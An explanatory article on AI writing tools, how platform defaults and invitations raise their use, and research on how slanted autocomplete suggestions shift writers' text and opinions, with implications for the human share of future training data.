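# Platform defaults for writing with AI and their effects on future training data

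## How AI writing tools and model training are connected

An AI writing tool is software that produces or changes text for people while they write. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Email services, social networks, online marketplaces and code editors now include such tools in the box where people type, often turned on by default. Some of the resulting text ends up on the public web, where companies that build language models collect text to train new ones. A setting in a writing tool could therefore affect what a future model learns.

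### Forms of AI coauthorship

In AI coauthorship, a person publishes or sends text that a language model partly drafted, completed or rewrote. It takes four main forms.

In sentence completion, the model suggests the next few words as the person types, and the person accepts them with a key or ignores them by typing on. In first drafting, the person gives the model a written instruction and gets back a whole message to edit, send or throw away. Researchers call revising a machine-written draft "post-editing" (*Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, 2026). In rewriting, the model changes the tone, length or order of a draft the person has already finished. In correction, it fixes only spelling, punctuation and grammar.

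These forms overlap, and people classify them differently. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) places each text on two scales, one for how existing text was edited and one for how new text was produced. The first runs from spelling correction through grammar and local style to restructuring a whole argument. The second runs from purely human writing through completion to drafts that a model wrote from a short instruction, a detailed one, a long conversation or an automated pipeline. For example, Xexéo declares that the article itself went through global restructuring and that a model generated it in an iterative conversation, with a full human review afterwards.

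Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) use a single scale of four classes in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*. The classes are human-written text; text with low AI involvement, where the model touches up words and sentences; text with high AI involvement, where the model reorganizes a human draft but keeps its facts; and fully generated text, where the person supplied only a topic or direction. Both schemes treat the step from polishing sentences to rearranging ideas as important. Sentence completion has no obvious place in Zhao and colleagues' scheme, though Gmail has offered it since 2018.

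The human share of a body of text is the fraction that people wrote without a model drafting or rewriting it. It includes an essay in which a model fixed only the commas, but not one that a model expanded from a single line. An email in which the writer accepted three suggested phrases could be counted as either, so an estimate of the human share depends on where the estimator drew the line. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the degree of AI involvement is a property of how someone wrote the text, which nobody can observe directly in the finished text. Detectors, which are programs that estimate from wording whether a model wrote or edited a text, will therefore flag some human writing and miss some machine writing.

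### From suggested replies to whole drafts

Gmail is a good example of how these tools developed because Google documented most of the stages. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) introduced Smart Reply, which read an incoming message and suggested a few short answers that the user could edit or send with a tap. It first ran in Inbox, a separate mail app. Such a tool was useful because many replies are short. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) found in *Smart Reply* that about a quarter of the replies they studied had 20 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or another small unit of text). Smart Reply ranked responses from a fixed set, which Google had built from common email sentences and screened for quality. It then picked a few that differed in meaning. In 2016 it assisted with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on phones, and the share was about 12% when Strope and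 Kurzweil (2017) announced a version for Gmail itself in *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*.

Smart Compose followed in 2018 and suggested text as the user wrote a sentence. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system made a new prediction at almost every keystroke and had to return it within 60 milliseconds nine times out of ten. Smart Compose showed only its top suggestion, and only when the model gave that suggestion a high enough probability. Its suggestions did not come from a fixed list of answers. According to *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), Smart Compose supports manual writing, whereas Smart Reply replaces it.

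In March 2023, Kurian (2023) announced in *The next generation of AI for developers and Google Workspace* that users could type a topic in Gmail or Google Docs and instantly receive a whole draft. At first only a limited group of testers had this feature, and by August it was part of a paid add-on. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January 2026, made drafting free for all Gmail users, starting in the United States. Until July 2026, users could revise a draft only with presets such as "Formalize" and "Shorten". Since then, they have been able to describe the change in their own words, according to Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026). Other companies added similar features, and by 2026 most writing software could produce a full draft.

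### Defaults and invitations

A default is the setting or starting text that applies unless the user changes it. Gmail's Smart Compose suggestions had two different defaults within five months. In May 2018, they were off for consumers, and Lambert (2018), in *SUBJECT: Write emails faster with Smart Compose in Gmail*, told those who wanted them to enable "experimental access" in their settings. In September, Google's *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite* (2018) announced that they were on for everyone with a G Suite (business) account, though users could turn them off.

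Even in September, though, the machine-written suggestion appeared in the text box but became part of the email only if the writer accepted it. A default that fills the box with a draft before the user opens it goes further, because a user who only presses "send" sends the model's words. Both are defaults, but there is no reason to expect their effects to be the same size.

An invitation is an on-screen message or button that encourages a writer to use the AI tool, such as Gmail's "Help me write" button. In the version Google (2023) described, users who clicked the button could choose to have a draft written or to refine existing text. *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (Lee, Gero and colleagues, 2024), a review of 115 papers, distinguishes help that the user initiates from help that the system initiates. An invitation falls between the two, since the software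 displays the prompt and the user starts the drafting. Platforms can also combine an invitation with a default. Google did this in November 2026, when it began switching on the drafting tool by default for adult users of workplace accounts (Alamo, 2026, *Gmail Turned On AI for Your Whole Team. Decide Where It Stays*).

### How a language model is made

Collecting training data begins with a crawl, a bulk copy of public web pages made by programs called crawlers, which go from page to page and record what they find. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) reports that Common Crawl, the largest crawl open to the public, has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 and is released monthly. A site's owner can use a small file, robots.txt, to ask crawlers to keep out, but the request has no legal force of its own.

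Developers then use automatic methods to filter out duplicate pages, low-quality text and personal information such as addresses, and the remaining text becomes the training corpus. The crawl date limits which tools' output a corpus can include. Of three public corpora that Longpre and colleagues audited, C4 comes from a crawl of April 2019, RefinedWeb from crawls up to February 2023 and Dolma from crawls up to June 2023. None can contain much text from the drafting tools that Google first announced in March 2023.

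Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in the corpus. Write the tokens of a document as x1, x2, x3 and so on. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise the sum

log P(x1) + log P(x2 | x1) + log P(x3 | x1, x2) + …

over all the documents. Smart Reply and Smart Compose learned by essentially this rule, applied to email. An early prototype of Smart Reply gives a feel for its effects: it proposed "I love you" as an answer to nearly everything. Google traced this to the fact that the phrase is very common in replies, which made it a safe bet whenever the model was unsure. Engineers had to add a correction for phrases that are common everywhere. What is frequent in the training text becomes probable in the output, unless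 someone intervenes. And the sum above has no term for authorship. A phrase that a writer accepted with the Tab key counts exactly as much as one the writer typed.

After pretraining alone, a model can reliably only continue text. Post-training then trains it on chosen examples, ratings and written principles to shape how it behaves as an assistant, including whether it answers a question and in what tone. Developers have far more direct control over this stage than over the crawled web text used in pretraining.

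### The causal chain

A writing tool's default settings could affect later models in six steps. The default leads more people to use the tool, and its suggestions change what each of them writes. Texts by different people become more alike, and the human share of public text falls. Later models learn from that text, and their values may shift. Each step could hold or fail separately, so good evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

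The first link concerns the adoption rate, the share of writers or texts that use the tool when it is available. For this link to hold, the rate must be higher among people who find the tool switched on than among similar people who must switch it on themselves. Similar groups are hard to find. In Google's two launches of Smart Compose, for example, the consumers who turned on an experimental feature in their settings were unlike the employees whose work email had it switched on for them. A difference in use between them would reflect both the setting and the differences between the groups. Randomly assigning people to each setting avoids this problem. The definition of use also matters, since a suggestion that the writer sees but doesn't accept adds nothing to the text.

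The second link, that suggestions change what people write, needs testing because a suggestion may match what the writer would have typed anyway. Chen and colleagues graded Smart Compose partly on how often its suggestions matched, word for word, what the writers of real emails had gone on to type. A system with a perfect score would save keystrokes without changing the text. The largest model in that comparison matched about 85% of the time with one-word suggestions and 44% with five-word ones, so longer suggestions leave more room for change, and complete drafts presumably leave the most. But a mismatch changes the text only if the writer accepts the suggestion. Establishing the link therefore requires texts that people wrote with suggestions and a good estimate of what they would have written without them, which usually means a control group on the same task.

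Convergence, which some of the literature calls homogenization, is a rise in the similarity of texts written by different people. It does not follow from the second link, because a tool could reinforce each writer's own habits. Google, for example, advertises its suggested replies as matching how the user writes. If such tailoring works well, texts might change a great deal and stay as varied as before. Evidence of convergence would come from having many people write on the same subject, some with the tool and some without, and finding that the texts written with the tool are more similar to one another than those written without it.

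The fourth link does not depend on the third. If more people publish machine-drafted text, the human share falls whether or not the texts resemble each other. Convergence would affect what later models learn, not how much machine-written text there is. The fourth link does require that the text reach the public. Email mostly doesn't, so even a very effective default in Gmail could leave the public web almost unchanged, while one on a social network or a marketplace would affect it directly. To confirm the link, an observer would have to see the human share fall after the default changed, and fall further than it would have anyway, since people can also paste in text from a chatbot and some sites publish machine-written pages with no human writer. A change will also show up much sooner in new text, published in a given period, than in standing text, which is everything online at a given moment,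 including old pages. Researchers who estimate the amount of AI text online therefore have to specify which of the two they are measuring.

For the fifth link, the coauthored text has to get into a crawl, survive filtering and end up in the corpus that a developer uses. The resulting model must then differ measurably from one trained on a corpus with a higher share of human-written text. A company can also bypass the web by training on text from its own service. Chen and colleagues built Smart Compose from about 8 billion English messages that Gmail users had composed. If a company retrains such a system on later messages, the training data will include phrases that the earlier system suggested, unless the company removes them.

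The last link is between coauthored text and a later model's values, meaning the stances, priorities and dispositions to act that the model shows consistently when tested. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. Coauthored text could change a later model's style, such as the phrases it uses most, without changing its values. For values to shift, the coauthored text would first have to express different stances or priorities from those its human writers would have expressed on their own, which corrected punctuation does not do. The difference would then have to appear in tests of the later model and persist after post-training, which developers use to set such behavior. Comparing successive commercial models is a poor way to test for this shift, because they also differ in size, other training data and post-training. A cleaner test is to train two models that differ only in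 the share of coauthored text in their training data, and to give both the same questions.

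## How defaults and invitations raise the use of AI writing tools

A company can affect how much people use a writing tool by giving them access to it, urging them to try it, or turning it on by default. Researchers have measured how often people use AI writing tools after getting access or an invitation. There is much less evidence on AI writing tools that are on by default, and the case that defaults have a strong effect rests mostly on evidence from pension plans, organ donation and web browsers.

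### Why people keep defaults

People keep a default for at least three reasons, which *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Changing a default takes effort, and many people never notice that they have a choice (ease). Some read it as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). People also tend to treat the current state as something they already own, so giving it up feels like a loss (endowment). In the studies the paper reviewed, defaults had larger effects when they worked through endorsement or endowment.

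Defaults could raise the use of an AI writing tool in three ways. An employee whose work email comes with a drafting button may assume that the employer approves of using it. A draft already in the box may feel like finished work, which would make deleting it harder than never asking for it. And opting out can require more than a few clicks. Google built its Gemini model into Gmail's "smart features" in 2025, and Brinkmann (2025) pointed out in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default* that users who turn Gemini off lose other features too.

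A pension plan that enrolls workers automatically keeps taking contributions while they do nothing, but a drafting button that is on by default produces no text until someone clicks it. The pension results therefore apply best to boxes that the software fills in advance, and only loosely to a visible button that users still have to click.

### The size of default effects

*The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts two classic studies in which defaults had large effects. In one, 86% of new employees joined a retirement savings plan when joining was the default, and 50% joined when it was not. In the other, 82% of participants chose to be organ donors when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Almost the whole gap in the donation study therefore came from the default against donating, which kept the rate far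 below what people chose without a default. The same might be true of a writing tool that is off by default. Turning it on by default could mostly remove a barrier, rather than push people to use it when they otherwise wouldn't have chosen to.

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Most of the studies found a positive effect, but several did not. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose that people's leanings toward an option follow a bell curve and that everyone above some cutoff picks it. If making that option the default shifts the whole curve by 0.68 standard deviations, and the shares before and after are equally far from 50%, the share who pick it rises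 from about 37% to about 63%. Columbia Business School's plain-language account of the same review gives the average as 27 percent, which matches this calculation if read as percentage points. Another review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), puts the effect of defaults at d = 0.58, but from only 14 estimates and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00.

These averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The dispute mostly concerns "nudges", small changes to how a choice is presented, which include defaults. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, it began with a meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects that reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed it in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and concluded that no evidence for nudges remained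 after an appropriate correction. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used a selection model, which assumes that results on one side of a significance threshold are more likely to be published. The model estimates the size of that advantage from the published results, then calculates what the average would have been without it. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), the corrected average was within 0.01 of zero, with a standard error of 0.02. Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025) describes a much larger review, which combined 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. Its small positive average was also statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction.

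Defaults could be among the techniques that work even if most others do very little. Replication Index argues that hundreds of studies with different methods, outcomes and populations cannot all share one true effect, so a single average, corrected or not, does not describe any particular intervention. But the studies of defaults come from the same kind of literature, with the same pressures on what gets published, and *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early work. An effect of 0.68 is therefore probably too high a forecast for a new setting, though zero seems too low. Neither number is about software, so field measurements of software defaults are a better guide.

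### Browser and search defaults

Phones come with a default web browser. Since March 7, 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple's and Google's phone systems to show users a list of browsers and ask them to pick one. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how this rule affected the use of Firefox, which neither system sets as the default. It compares the change in Firefox's daily use in the 27 EU countries with the change over the same weeks in 43 countries without the rule. This comparison removes lasting differences between countries and the effects of events that affect all of them at once. It still assumes that use would have followed similar trends in both groups if the rule had not been introduced.

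From 15 months after the rule took effect, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, but only 12% higher on Android phones. This is probably because more iPhone users saw the list of browsers. Apple showed it to everyone who opened Safari on an updated phone, and later showed it again to people who still had Safari as their default. Android showed it mainly on new or reset phones, and Chrome usually kept its place at the bottom of the home screen even when the user picked another browser. Akesson and colleagues estimate very roughly that Firefox use rose by 33% to 68% among Android users who saw a list. The effects built up slowly. In the first month, Firefox use rose by about 12% on iPhones and did not rise on Android, so a short study would have missed most of the change.

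Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers. The data cover only Firefox, which averaged about 870,000 daily iPhone users across the EU over the period. With so few users, Firefox could more than double its iPhone use even if most people kept their existing browser.

A choice screen makes people decide but doesn't change the setting for them. Asking people to choose doesn't always raise uptake. Akesson and colleagues cite a study of organ donation in which requiring a yes-or-no answer brought no more registrations than the usual opt-in form, unlike the 79% result above. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a trial designed to compare the two approaches directly for search engines, in 15 conditions on computers and phones. In some conditions, participants only have to choose a search engine. In another, they install a small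 program that makes DuckDuckGo, a smaller rival to Google, the default on their iPhones. A second phase, after a delay, tests whether any change lasts. When Kandula and colleagues described the trial in September 2025, they were still collecting data and gave no results.

### How software steers people toward AI tools

Many programs do more to encourage the use of AI features than provide a plain button. For *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in software that had previously worked without generative AI. They gathered 90 examples from 53 programs and apps over four months from September 2024.

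Some companies displayed AI features prominently. In the note-taking program Notion, they took up nearly a third of the toolbar that appears when a user selects text, and they were closest to the cursor. On LinkedIn, which has since removed AI writing features, a message window and a banner for an AI feature covered more than half of the screen. Adobe Photoshop showed users a pop-up about generative AI and, after they closed it, a second message suggesting the same feature. Other companies exempted AI features from the rules for everything else on the screen. Snapchat, for example, kept its assistant at the top of the list of conversations even if the user never wrote to it, while conversations with friends moved down as they went quiet.

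Some designs got in the way of people who did not want AI at all. In Notion, pressing the space bar on an empty line opened the AI assistant, which was easy to do by accident, whereas every other command needed a slash. Notion also put an "AI Summary" field in each new database by default. Users could delete any other field, but they could only "ignore" this one. Elsewhere, users could often choose "maybe later" but could not decline permanently.

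Beignon and colleagues criticize these designs, mainly because of AI's environmental impact. They recorded each new AI-related change they came across, along with cases from social media, and warn that the collection is not representative because it leans toward the apps they use every day. They give no counts or percentages and did not measure whether any of the designs raised use. The Notion example suggests caution about companies' own adoption figures. If a company counts each opening of the assistant as use, an easily pressed key will raise the adoption rate even when people add no AI text to their notes.

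In October 2025, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, made generally available a feature that comes closer to writing by default. Programmers save their work in "commits", each with a short message describing the change, and these messages are public if the project is public. According to GitHub (2025), when someone edits a file on the site with the feature enabled, the Copilot assistant automatically suggests the message and labels it as generated. GitHub already supplied stock messages for some actions, such as "Delete" followed by the file's name, so users were used to finding text there.

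### How much people use a tool they have

Access alone leads many workers, but far from all, to use an AI tool. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers in 66 firms, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot inside their usual programs for email, documents and meetings. In early results, nearly 40% of the workers with access used it regularly. Not all of that use was writing, since Copilot can also summarize email and meetings. Workers who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 31% (3.6 hours) less time on email.

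The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com records which texts its AI tool wrote. In April 2023 it gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that wrote a cover letter to fit a job post. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5 million letters to more than 100,000 jobs. Of the workers with access, 62% used the button at least once, but it produced only 17% of all the letters. Workers with access sent about 85% of the letters in the sample, so the tool wrote roughly a fifth of theirs. The share of people who have ever tried a tool can therefore be several times higher than the share of texts it writes, and the human share of public text depends on the second figure.

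The 17% covers only letters written with that button. GPT-4 had come out a month before, and a letter written with a chatbot and pasted in would count as unassisted. Workers sent most of the button's letters with little or no editing. Those who had written better letters beforehand spent more time revising the drafts, and more editing was associated with a better chance of a job offer.

The AI-written letters also made tailoring a letter less valuable on the site. Cui and colleagues estimate that using the tool raised the similarity of a letter's keywords to those of the job post by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have raised the chance of a reply by 3.56 percentage points from a base of about 7%, though this estimate is statistically weak and the benefit faded after two months. Meanwhile, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by half. Galdin and Silbert (2025),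 in *Making Talk Cheap*, found the same shift on the same site with a different measure. Before language models spread, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker as much as asking $26 less for the work. Afterwards that advantage shrank sharply. It shrank even for people who tailored their letters by hand, which gives them less reason to keep doing so and could increase the use of AI tools even if the settings stay the same.

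On Freelancer.com, workers had to click before the tool wrote anything. Alibaba tested an assistant that wrote automatically, for customer service agents who answer questions about orders on its shopping site Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week trial in early 2024 with 5,940 recently hired agents, about half of whom were randomly chosen to receive the assistant. At the start of a chat, it displayed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution in a separate box. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it.

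Agents used the suggestions in 21.5% of chats, though 17.9% of agents never used one and 6.2% used one in every chat. Newer agents and those with lower customer ratings used the assistant more, and agents handling several chats at once used it less. Use rose steadily over the four weeks, whereas one would expect a decline if novelty had been the main attraction. The growth came from suggestions that agents sent unedited, while the rate of editing stayed about the same. Ni and colleagues think the agents were simply getting more familiar with the tool. The trial was short and covered private messages at work, but if public writing tools follow the same pattern, an early measurement would understate both how much people use them and how much of the text goes out unedited.

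### What invitations add

The largest measured response to an invitation comes from another online labor market. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, studied 181,962 newly registered employers, whom the platform randomly assigned to two groups in the summer of 2023. Employers in the control group wrote their job posts in an empty box. The others first saw two buttons, "get started using AI" and "I'll do it without AI". Those who chose AI described the job in a sentence or two and received a full draft, with a message urging them to review it and make it their own.

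Employers accepted the AI draft for 75% of the job posts in the invited group. Few made much use of the buttons for revising it, and the most popular, "Make it casual", was used 3.3% of the time. Wiles and Horton measured how closely the final posts matched the drafts on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Final posts in the invited group scored 0.65 on average against their AI drafts. Because any two descriptions of the same job will overlap, the platform also generated drafts for the control group without showing them to anyone, and the control group's posts scored 0.3 against these hidden drafts. The gap is good evidence that the drafts changed what employers published, but part of it may arise because the invited group's drafts drew on the employer's own description of the job, while the hidden drafts drew only on details such as the title, budget and required skills.

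Invited employers were also 20% more likely to publish a post and spent 40% less time writing it. So for every 100 posts from the control group, an invited group of the same size would publish about 120, of which about 90 would have started as AI drafts if the 75% figure holds for published posts. An invitation can thus lower the human share of a site's text both by replacing human drafts and by adding AI drafts of posts that nobody would otherwise have finished. The extra posts led to no extra hires. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), a newer version of the study, reports a 19% increase in posting and a 44% time saving. Wiles and Horton estimate that each post cost jobseekers and others six times as much as the employer saved.

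The difference between the 75% for job posts and the 17% for cover letters may not come from the two buttons, because the two groups of users also differ. The employers were posting their first job on the site, and most people who start a first post there never finish it, whereas freelancers write letters all the time and pay for the plan that includes the tool. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the invitation either, because the control group had no access to the platform's tool. It does show how many people accept a draft when they have to answer yes or no and neither answer is preselected. Uptake was also high on the petition site Change.org, where over half of petitions used the site's AI tool. Since 75% of employers already said yes, a default that gave every employer a draft could add at most the remaining 25% of posts. Hiding the offer in a menu could plausibly reduce use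 by much more than that.

Everyone in a Microsoft trial had the same AI writing tool, so the trial could measure the effect of an invitation separately from the effect of access. Ahmad, Fourney and Horvitz (2024), in *Measuring AI Adoption Across Randomized Nudges*, registered a comparison of seven groups of email users. The tool, Coach, comments on the tone and clarity of an email as the user writes it. One group sees no invitation. A second sees the product team's original line, "Need a hand with this email? Try Coach to get feedback!", and a third sees the same line with "AI-generated" before "feedback". Two more groups see invitations that describe what Coach can do, with one mentioning tips and the other a rewrite of the message. The last two groups read that Coach has already created the tips or the rewritten message, "now waiting for you".

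The wordings test different ideas about why people accept help. Comparing tips with a rewritten message would show whether people respond more to advice or to an offer to do the work for them. The "waiting for you" versions present the help as something the user already has, so they seem to draw on the sense of ownership that helps defaults work. Ahmad and colleagues also planned to record whether people who tried the tool then pressed "apply suggestions", to distinguish curiosity from actual changes to the email.

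About 1 million business users were eligible for the trial, or some 145,000 per group, which also included about 17 million eligible consumers for a month in early 2025. Far fewer would see an invitation, because the software displays one only under certain conditions. An early test with 30,000 users produced about 10,000 invitations in two weeks. The trial's intervention period ended in February 2025, but no results appear to be public. A smaller trial, *Moving Laggards*, is registered for May to October 2026. It randomly assigns about 10,000 employees of a large European bank to emails encouraging AI use, to training, to both or to neither. It too has a published design but no published results so far.

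### Tools that are on by default

None of these trials randomly assigned people to have the same AI writing tool on or off by default. Two recent cases show how companies use such defaults, and one might allow a rough test of their effect.

The first is a change to VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor. In March 2026 it gained a setting, initially off, that adds the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to a commit when AI has contributed code. On April 16 a member of the VS Code team approved changing the default from "off" to "all", and the change had no release note. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, the new default credited Copilot in every commit that involved any AI interaction. The line also appeared in commits that people had written without AI, even when they had disabled the editor's AI features. VS Code added it after the programmer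 had finished the commit, so the programmer could not remove it first. When heise tested version 1.118 for *WTF*, the default was "chatAndAgent", so some users may not have had the broadest setting.

The team member who had approved the change apologized, and Microsoft turned the setting off again and corrected the false credits. Developers had complained that the line could get them into trouble with employers who ban unapproved AI tools, as Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported. The case matters for measuring the human share of public text because the default changed how code was credited, but not who wrote it, for people who had never touched the setting. Commits with AI code can go unlabeled when the setting is off, and the bug falsely labeled some human work as AI-assisted when it was on. A count of AI-assisted code based on that line would have shown a jump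 in the spring of 2026 that came partly from the default.

In the other case, Google (2026) announced on November 10 that Gmail's "Help me write" drafting tool would be on by default for all adults with work or school accounts, with a rollout of up to 15 days. Until then, only consumers and customers with certain business plans had it. Users and their organization's administrators can turn it off.

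But the tool is available only to people who have Gmail's smart features enabled. Google's help pages say those features are off by default in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. For work accounts, the default depends on where the organization is based, according to Google's guide for administrators. So the tool is opt-out for an organization based in Chicago but opt-in for one based in Paris, unless someone there has already enabled smart features.

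This difference could support a comparison like the one for Firefox. If use of the tool on work accounts rose faster after November 10 in countries where smart features are on by default, and the two groups of countries had followed similar trends before, the default would be a likely cause. The comparison would have weaknesses, though. An older Google help page, *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization*, says that a pop-up asks users to decide if the setting is off and the administrator has not chosen a value. Some European workers would therefore be making an active choice, which in the organ-donation study produced results close to those of an opt-out default. Smart features may also be on in some EU accounts where they should be off, as Brinkmann found in one of his. Google presumably has the counts needed for this comparison, but no adoption figures by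 region appear to be public.

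## What suggestions do to one writer's text and opinions

A writing tool's effect on the text depends on how people respond to its suggestions. Many stop working out what to say next and start judging the model's suggestion instead. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reactive writing" and describes how it unfolds during a session.

### From recalling ideas to judging suggestions

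Bhat and colleagues recruited 19 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that suggested text at the cursor whenever they paused for about two seconds. The assistant ran on the language model GPT-3, and the researchers set it to suggest text either for or against social media so that its influence would be easier to see. Right after each session, they played a recording of it back to the writer, pausing at moments such as the arrival of a suggestion to ask what the writer had been thinking.

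They also analyzed logs of 1,291 sessions, 462 of them without AI, from an earlier experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The analysis therefore explains the 2023 result in more detail but does not confirm it independently.

In classical accounts of writing, people first search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. Writers often pause typing during that search, and these pauses also triggered the assistant's suggestions. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Judging suggestions also takes time. Writers with the assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues calculate that the control group's pauses would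 have brought up suggestions for 72 seconds, so the writers with AI spent at least 37 seconds evaluating them.

A text's topic or stance can change when the writer decides whether to accept a suggestion. Most interviewees asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, and some accepted anything that did not contradict what they meant to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". The writer could agree with each claim but had not chosen which claims to consider. Two participants came to trust the assistant so much that they pressed Tab before reading the whole sentence.

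After accepting a suggestion, writers edited it to sound more like themselves or added examples from their own lives, but they usually kept its framing. One writer was unsure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and kept the rest. Suggestions could also steer the text when writers rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with their assistant wrote rebuttals on subjects the suggestions had introduced. Most interviewees still felt fully in control because they could refuse or change anything. Three found the assistant mainly intrusive, and one of them tried to type too fast for it to interrupt.

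The logs show a similar pattern on a larger scale. Writers who saw at least one suggestion about a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, that would mean about 50%. Counting only the words that writers typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise the same 20% to about 29%. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continued whatever the writer had already typed, so someone writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. But the assistant's side was assigned at random, so the writers' own interests cannot explain why people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

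### Assistants set to favor one side

The 2023 experiment randomly divided 1,506 Americans into three groups of about 500. One group wrote without help, one with an assistant that favored social media, and one with an assistant that criticized it. The software added a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model which side to argue. It repeated the instruction just before the latest sentence because the model otherwise tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side.

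Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. Writers with the positive assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Averaged over whole posts, each shift was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Haste explains some of the shift, as people who finished in under 160 seconds shifted the most. But those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time to write five sentences, still shifted by d = 0.34.

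The writers' own opinions shifted less than half as far as their text, measured in standard deviations. In a survey after the task, 45% of the group with the positive assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Only 10% of participants who shared their assistant's view, and 30% of those who did not, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

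Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the 2023 researchers, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words in favor of testing, and a third read a list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

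People who wrote with the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they just wrote, or infer their opinions from it. Writing may also make one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

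Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. This fits the interviews, in which rejected suggestions still gave people ideas. But this shift is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the average participant in other ways.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved toward its slant, and those of the control group did not. The researchers told some participants before they wrote, and others straight afterward, that the assistant was biased, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete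 doesn't just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

### How much suggested wording writers reuse

A writer can take an idea from a suggestion without taking its words. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured the reuse of both ideas and wording among 47 people. Participants read a short story by O. Henry and then completed two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion beside the text box and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a set of bullet points for the creative task.

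To see how much overlap would occur anyway, Welzel and Vincent also compared the unaided responses with the suggestion those writers had not seen. A response and the suggestion shared 10.8% of their combined distinct words when the writer had seen the suggestion and 9.3% when the writer had not. Most of the increase came from the complete answers, which raised the overlap from 10.4% to 12.8%. The bullet points made no clear difference to wording. Writers who had seen the suggestion also matched its positive or negative tone more often, but a measure of similarity in overall meaning did not rise reliably.

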